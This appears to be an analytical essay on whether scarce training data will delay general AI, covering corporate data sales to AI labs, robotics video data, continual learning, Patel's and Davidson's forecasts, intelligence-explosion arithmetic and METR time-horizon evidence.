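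The flight attendants' union and 121 members of Congress objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google. The union withdrew its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. Google also promised to remove personal identities, let an independent assessor check the result, and not try to identify anyone. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The exclusions make sense for privacy, but safety and disciplinary records are among the few documents that show clearly which decisions went wrong.

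A market in the archives of failed startups is growing too. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a founder who got about $25,000 for his company's code and expected around $15,000 more for its files and chats. The broker, SimpleClosure, had handled more than 150 such deals since April. Surge uses this kind of material to build practice environments for agents. The manager in charge there said one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if the conversations are varied and detailed.

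*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, follows one fault through a company's records. An employee reports that she can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the likely cause in the office chat, somebody emails the solution, and the code archive stores the change that fixed the problem. Put together in order, these four records come close to demonstrating how to diagnose a fault. The article also describes a founder who turned down Mercor's offer of up to $300,000 for his startup's chats, files and meeting transcripts.

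Brokers now approach healthy companies as well. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) lists offers from $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files. Some brokers claim in their pitches that AI companies have spent more than $45 billion on private data, over six times willdepue's annual estimate. Brokers have a reason to quote a high figure because they want companies to sell, so the lower one is easier to believe.

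Prices are evidence only that buyers expect the data to be useful. No company has published a test that compares training on real workplace data with the alternatives. New laws may restrict the supply. A bill in Washington state would bar employers from selling workplace records for AI training, even with names removed (Wilkins, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, 2 December 2026).

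### Robots began without a stock of data

Text, images and code had accumulated for decades before anyone trained large models on them, but robot developers had no comparable collection of data on physical tasks. Robotics is therefore a useful test of whether a field can create its own data.

Developers have turned to video of people. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) reports that one company used more than a million hours of it. The video needs a lot of preparation because a human hand has different joints from a robot's gripper and the footage contains no motor commands. One group of researchers started with about 1,900 hours of first-person footage. Their software converted each human movement into one a robot could make, inserted robot arms into the picture, and filtered the results. This produced more than 18,000 hours of data in a robot's format, which they combined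 with demonstrations on real robots.

That is a more than ninefold increase, but all of it comes from 1,900 hours of human activity. Converted video can teach a robot where to reach for a cup but little about how hard to grip it, because a camera doesn't record what a person feels. This is one reason to include demonstrations on real robots. Another system Lorica describes also learns first from human and robot video, then from recorded robot movements, and finally adapts to the particular machine it will control.

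The scale of this work is growing quickly. The company with the million hours of video raised the amount it could process from 14,000 to 440,000 hours a week. That cut the time needed to process a million hours from well over a year to a little over two weeks.

Robots have improved less clearly than the supply of data. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel still judged them incapable of open-ended work. Robotics shows that a field with no data can collect a great deal within a few years, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Reed, but that a large collection doesn't guarantee skill. It also supports Reed's view that the data have to come from activity in the real world.

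Patel blames the learning methods, since the same robots do useful work when a person controls them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that a model that learned like a person would largely solve robotics, and that developers have to film people folding laundry in a thousand homes only because they lack one.

### Learning on the job

With continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience in use, developers would not need to collect all this data beforehand. A company could give the system a job, correct its mistakes and expect it to do better the next month. Patel thinks this matters more for the economy than adding skills in training. He argues that if models will soon learn this way, there is little point in paying for environments that teach them to use Excel, and that if they won't, general AI isn't close.

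Patel gives an example from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build one training process for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task. He argues that people are valuable to employers because they can learn a hundred such tasks from a colleague's explanation.

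Patel accepts that it is efficient to teach common skills in advance, such as using a web browser. But he thinks a large part of most jobs consists of other things, such as knowing one firm's habits, clients and exceptions.

In an earlier essay, Patel compared current systems to a series of saxophone students. The first tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries a difficult piece without ever having played. Patel argued that nobody could learn the saxophone this way, however many notes the teacher wrote. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the comparison underrates written instructions, because a model can read hundreds of thousands of words of them, build its own tools and restart from the same point as often as necessary.

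Notes are the simplest current substitute for continual learning. An agent saves what it learned in a file and reads the file at the start of its next session, as Frieder's agent did in the ARC games. This takes little effort, but it fails if the agent leaves out something important. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the improvement. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a comment beside the code, where the agent would see it before changing the code.

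A long prompt can preserve more detail than a summary. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, an employee hears and reads about 750,000 words in nine weeks of work, which would barely fit in a context window of one million tokens. An agent would fill the window much sooner, because its own reasoning and every screen it reads also use tokens.

Developers can also retrain a model on records of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, imagined them doing this every week and eventually every day, until they found a better method. Unlike keeping notes, frequent retraining risks making a model worse at some tasks, because training on one task can weaken its performance on another, as sometimes happened in the experiments by Xi and colleagues.

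Ryan Greenblatt, another of Patel's critics, thinks the difference between how models and people learn is one of degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each result, but Greenblatt sees both improving. Patel expected some company to release an early version of continual learning in 2026, and thought the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research before then.

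Learning on the job could also get around firms' refusal to sell their data. The reader who predicted that refusal proposed models that learn inside a company and send nothing back to their developer. This would protect the company's secrets, but copies of a model at different companies could not share what they learn.

Copies of a model that share what they learn could manage with much less efficient learning methods. Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents might work and bring their experience back to a central model. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing. If 10,000 copies pool their records, they can learn in about five weeks what a person learns in a year. Patel expects the benefit of adding copies to shrink as their number grows, because the millionth AI consultant will seldom meet a problem that none of the others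 has seen.

Pooling what copies of an AI learn is least useful for work that rarely happens or takes years to judge. A reader of Patel's essay gave the example of winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. And while 1,000 copies could run 1,000 companies, it would still take ten years to learn which ten-year plans had worked.

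## Whether scarce data will delay general intelligence

Most forecasters accept that AI models learn from far more data than people do, but they disagree about what follows. Dwarkesh Patel thinks companies can profit from models that learn very inefficiently by buying data for one valuable task after another. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to take over AI research and then find a way to learn from much less data. The founders of two new laboratories think today's methods have limits and people should look for a better method now.

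All of them accept the premise about exposure, at least for today's models. Patel and Davidson reject the premise that the existing stock of human-made data is irreplaceable. Patel points to paid experts and practice tasks, while Davidson thinks AI systems will generate some of the data and come to need less of it. The laboratories' backers accept more of the pessimistic argument than either, including the claim that the web is used up, but they are betting that models can be made to learn as efficiently as people.

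### Buying one skill at a time

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who must read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because most of their working life would be over by the time they qualified, and they could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do this reading in training, and its developer can then sell the skill in billions of sessions.

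Training data is easier to justify paying for when a task is common, because the cost is spread over more uses. If an occupation needed 24,667 practice tasks, as many as DeepSeek used for coding, and each cost $2,000, the total would be $49 million. That would add 5 cents to the cost of each use if customers used the skill a billion times, but $4,900 if they used it 10,000 times, and most employers would then rather pay a person.

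Patel's argument therefore implies that AI will soon do the common parts of office work well, while people will still do the rare tasks. He says the share of rare tasks in a job depends more on the job than on AI. He thinks software engineers face unfamiliar problems every day. In June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028, largely because their work complements AI's.

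Competition makes rare tasks even less attractive to a developer. Patel believes open models stay within months of the best closed ones because rivals can train on a leading model's answers, and so benefit from data that somebody else paid for. If rivals caught up in four months, a skill that customers use 100,000 times a year would be used only about 33,000 times before then.

A commenter on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* went further, and argued that the way companies train models could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models stayed much less efficient than the brain. Companies look for valuable skills that their models lack, collect data or build practice tasks for them, add these to the next big training run and start again. A company that works this way is itself a kind of learner. In two years, this process taught models a range of mathematics that takes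 a student several times as long to learn.

The commenter also expected the process to speed up, partly because AI already helps with the programming it requires, and partly because each new skill might make the next one easier to learn. To estimate roughly how much the second effect matters, suppose the first of 1,000 occupations needs 24,667 practice tasks, and each later one needs slightly fewer than the one before.

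| Saving from one occupation to the next | Cost of all 1,000 | Tasks needed for the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49 billion | 24,667 |
| 0.1% | $31 billion | about 9,100 |
| 1% | $4.9 billion | about 1 |

If the saving is 1%, the last occupation takes a single example, and the model is general in the sense that it can learn almost any job. If the saving is 0.1%, the last occupation still takes thousands of examples. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, and the commenter listed it among the things most worth measuring.

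Beren Millidge, who wrote the post, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts: models that need this much handmade material probably lack "the critical core of learning". Millidge compares making this material to building the expert systems of an earlier era, when programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Millidge expects that covering every skill this way would be slow, extremely expensive and unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

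The objection about expense looks weaker now, since even $49 billion is less than three times what OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The supply of experts is a more serious limit. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for leading developers. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", meaning specialists in attacking AI systems. Developers can't quickly get more of these specialists by spending more, and McIntyre warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

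Another commenter doubted that an AI could do a job just by learning each of its tasks. They expected that by 2030 AI would complete projects lasting one to three years about half the time, but would reach 80% reliability only on work lasting one to three months, which isn't enough to replace a manager.

### Davidson's forecast

Davidson thinks scarce data matter most before AI can do AI research by itself. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. If training on one kind of task continues to help only a little with others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training tasks for nearly every part of AI research. He accepts that this could cause a significant delay.

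He marks the end of this period as the point when a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. He guesses that the two together would then do ten times as much thinking as before. If about half of research progress comes from thinking and half from computing power, software would improve about three times (10^0.5) as fast. AI as a whole would improve only about twice as fast, because the supply of chips would not speed up.

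After that, AI systems might improve AI software faster and faster on much the same hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* calls this a software intelligence explosion. Davidson doesn't expect a shortage of text to stop it, because better software achieves the same ability with less computation and data, and researchers can reuse data across experiments. But he does expect two other problems.

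He calls one of them the paradigm tax. AI systems understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If AI systems invent a method as important as the transformer, no such material will exist for it. A few AI-written papers would not be enough for a learner that needs thousands of examples, so developers would have to generate many varied explanations and working programs. Epoch AI's experiment with the training method SDPO fits this account, since Claude Fable 5 couldn't match the method even when given the paper.

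Davidson thinks scarce data will stop holding AI back once AI learns as efficiently as people do. AI would then have the advantage, because thousands of copies could practise a new technique at once, while a person's experience of it is limited to the time since it was invented.

Progress could also slow when developers run out of human examples to copy. They have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good demonstrations, which brings it closer to the standard of the best people. To go beyond that standard, an AI system would have to think for a long time to produce a better demonstration than any it had seen, and then train on the result. Davidson thinks this will work, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already build tasks that they couldn't do themselves. But he expects this method to be slower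 than collecting human demonstrations, such as by hiring a banker to build a spreadsheet.

He would be surprised if the two factors together more than doubled the length of the explosion. He guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

### Whether a constant handicap stops acceleration

Davidson says these handicaps would slow each step, but each could still be faster than the last. In his example, an intelligence explosion without them would take four months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and another month to reach superintelligence. With them, the same steps would take six months and a month and a half.

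Suppose three equal steps of progress would take 12, 6 and 3 months if data were not scarce.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 41.6 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

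If a handicap lengthens every step by the same proportion, each step still takes half as long as the one before. Davidson's arithmetic is right, however large the handicap is. If step times kept halving forever, the steps would take a total of 24 months without a handicap, or 36 months if each step took 50% longer.

If the handicap instead grows by half at each step, progress still speeds up, but the infinite series of steps now takes 72 months in total. If it doubles at each step, it exactly cancels the acceleration, and if it grows any faster, progress slows down. The conclusion therefore depends on the handicap growing more slowly than the underlying research speeds up.

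Davidson expects the problem to stay about the same because every new method starts with no text written about it, and every step above human level lacks human examples. That is true, but the gaps could accumulate. The first new method would be described mostly in terms that people have already written about, while the fifth might build on four earlier inventions that people haven't written about either. Checking the work may also get harder as it moves further beyond what any expert can judge.

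Part of the research, however, would go into learning from less data, and each success would reduce the data needed for the next invention. Davidson also points out that if data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the human standard, developers already face much of this difficulty, and progress has not obviously slowed.

Limited computing power makes it harder to replace scarce data. In this scenario the number of chips stays roughly constant, and AI systems need them to write the new text, think at length about better demonstrations and run experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the most important past improvements worked better at larger scales. Davidson concedes that this constraint could prevent an explosion altogether, though he counts it as a shortage of computation. That classification is fair, but a company that has to generate its own data will be short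 of both data and computing power.

One reader of the essay raised a more basic doubt about whether AI research can accelerate much before AI learns about as efficiently as a person. The reader argued that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and a researcher who needs enormous numbers of examples will always be out of date. On that view, a more efficient learning method has to come before the explosion.

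### Laboratories looking for a new method

According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, a company called Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build models that learn more as people do. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. It is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples.

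Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded the other company, Core Automation, and was seeking to raise $500 million to $1 billion. Tworek wants models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience, which he considers essential for general intelligence. He says he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there.

A hundredfold saving in data would help a lot, though it would still fall far short of human efficiency. A model that now needs 33 trillion tokens would need 330 billion, which is 1,650 times as many as a person encounters by adulthood. But the saving would delay a text shortage by about five years at the growth rate Epoch AI assumed for training sets, or eleven at the slower rate of published training sets. If it also applied to practice, an occupation would need about 250 practice tasks instead of 24,667.

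The case for looking for a better method now rests partly on how companies choose their projects. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, describes a school of thought that puts general intelligence two or three breakthroughs away and favours projects that may take five to ten years. Companies that put computing power first, he writes, prefer results within one or two years. Cahn is not neutral, since Sequoia has invested in Flapping Airplanes, and his claim that internet data has run out goes further than Epoch's estimates support. Even without that claim, the lack of records for most jobs is reason enough to want a better method.

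Davidson and Patel both describe a different plan, in which automated researchers find the method. Patel says the leading companies hope to deal with jobs full of unfamiliar problems this way, but he leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently can find a more efficient way to learn. Benjamin Todd is more confident, arguing in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that discovering a better learning algorithm is probably itself a task with a checkable result, so it might take as little as a year. Q Labs' contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens gives this some support, because it measures one kind of data efficiency automatically.

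Tom Reed argues that most work has never been recorded in a usable form, and he doubts that the search can stay inside a data centre. He told Transformer that inventing new paradigms is "precisely the kind of thing" at which automated researchers will be weaker. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and narrated the job, he would expect months of recording before training could begin, a failed first attempt, and then more time to learn how to use such unfamiliar data. Other sceptics say the problem is circular, because models don't understand messy workplaces well enough to simulate them and won't until they have data from them.

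Davidson answers that a company needs few real tasks if it uses them to test a method rather than to teach it everything. Statistics partly support him. If a new method successfully learned all of 20 real jobs chosen at random, the company could be 95% confident that it would succeed at 86% or more of such jobs.

Time is harder to save. The company can run 20 trials at once, but if learning a job takes four months and the method needs five rounds of revision, testing takes 20 months. For work that gives results within a day, testing could take a week. Reed's doubts therefore apply most to work that is slow to judge, where a method that has passed only quick tests might still fail.

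### Forecasts and events since the warning about peak data

AI models have kept improving quickly since Ilya Sutskever spoke of "peak data" in 2024, which suggests that scarce data was not about to stop progress then. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

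Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same measurements, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Growth was about tenfold a year both then and in November, so the slowdown had not yet arrived.

This is strong evidence against a general halt, and it supports both Patel's economic argument and Davidson's forecast. Companies kept improving their models at software after the warning, without a method that learns as efficiently as a person. It is much weaker evidence about rare tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human working times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The measure therefore leaves out most of what an experienced employee knows about a particular firm, and Patel considers such knowledge a large part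 of many jobs. METR also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with internal data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes.

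Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong. The comparison has weaknesses, and Naam discusses some of them, such as the chance that employees gave the models impossible tasks. It also counts more against extrapolations than against METR's own measurements. Still, a gap this large supports Patel's view that everyday work contains much that training has not covered. It doesn't show that a lack of data causes the gap, since vague instructions would have a similar effect.

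METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasised the same contrast ten days earlier in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Reed and the new laboratories would expect this, because practice works best where results are easy to score. But Kapoor and his co-authors think that changes in people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If they are right, we could infer little from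 slow adoption about whether data are scarce.

Todd replies that AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. On a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models would match experts in the first half of 2028 if the recent trend continued. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. That is plausible for tasks like these, which experts can grade in an afternoon. The results don't show whether it also holds for work such as running a company, where nobody knows the right answer for years.

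The evidence most favourable to Davidson is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

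The *AI 2027* forecasters shortened their timelines within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the odds of one before 2029 at 50%.

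A doubling happens to match Davidson's rough guess for the point where AI equals human researchers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that point, since people still direct the work. The result makes a long delay before automated AI research less likely. It doesn't test the two problems he describes, because both become serious only after AI has moved well beyond what people have written and can demonstrate.

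Past forecasts, which Todd scored over an 18-month period in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), are another check. Professional forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Customers evidently pay a great deal for skills that models learned inefficiently, as we would expect if Patel's argument is right.

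But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. They did underestimate the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Past underestimates of AI are a reason to distrust predictions that progress will soon halt, but they don't show whether models need a new learning method to do the work they still do badly.

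A better test of that question may come in 2027. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. If that happens with methods close to today's, the argument that general intelligence requires a wholly new method will be much weaker, and developers will no longer need to pay in advance for data on rare tasks.
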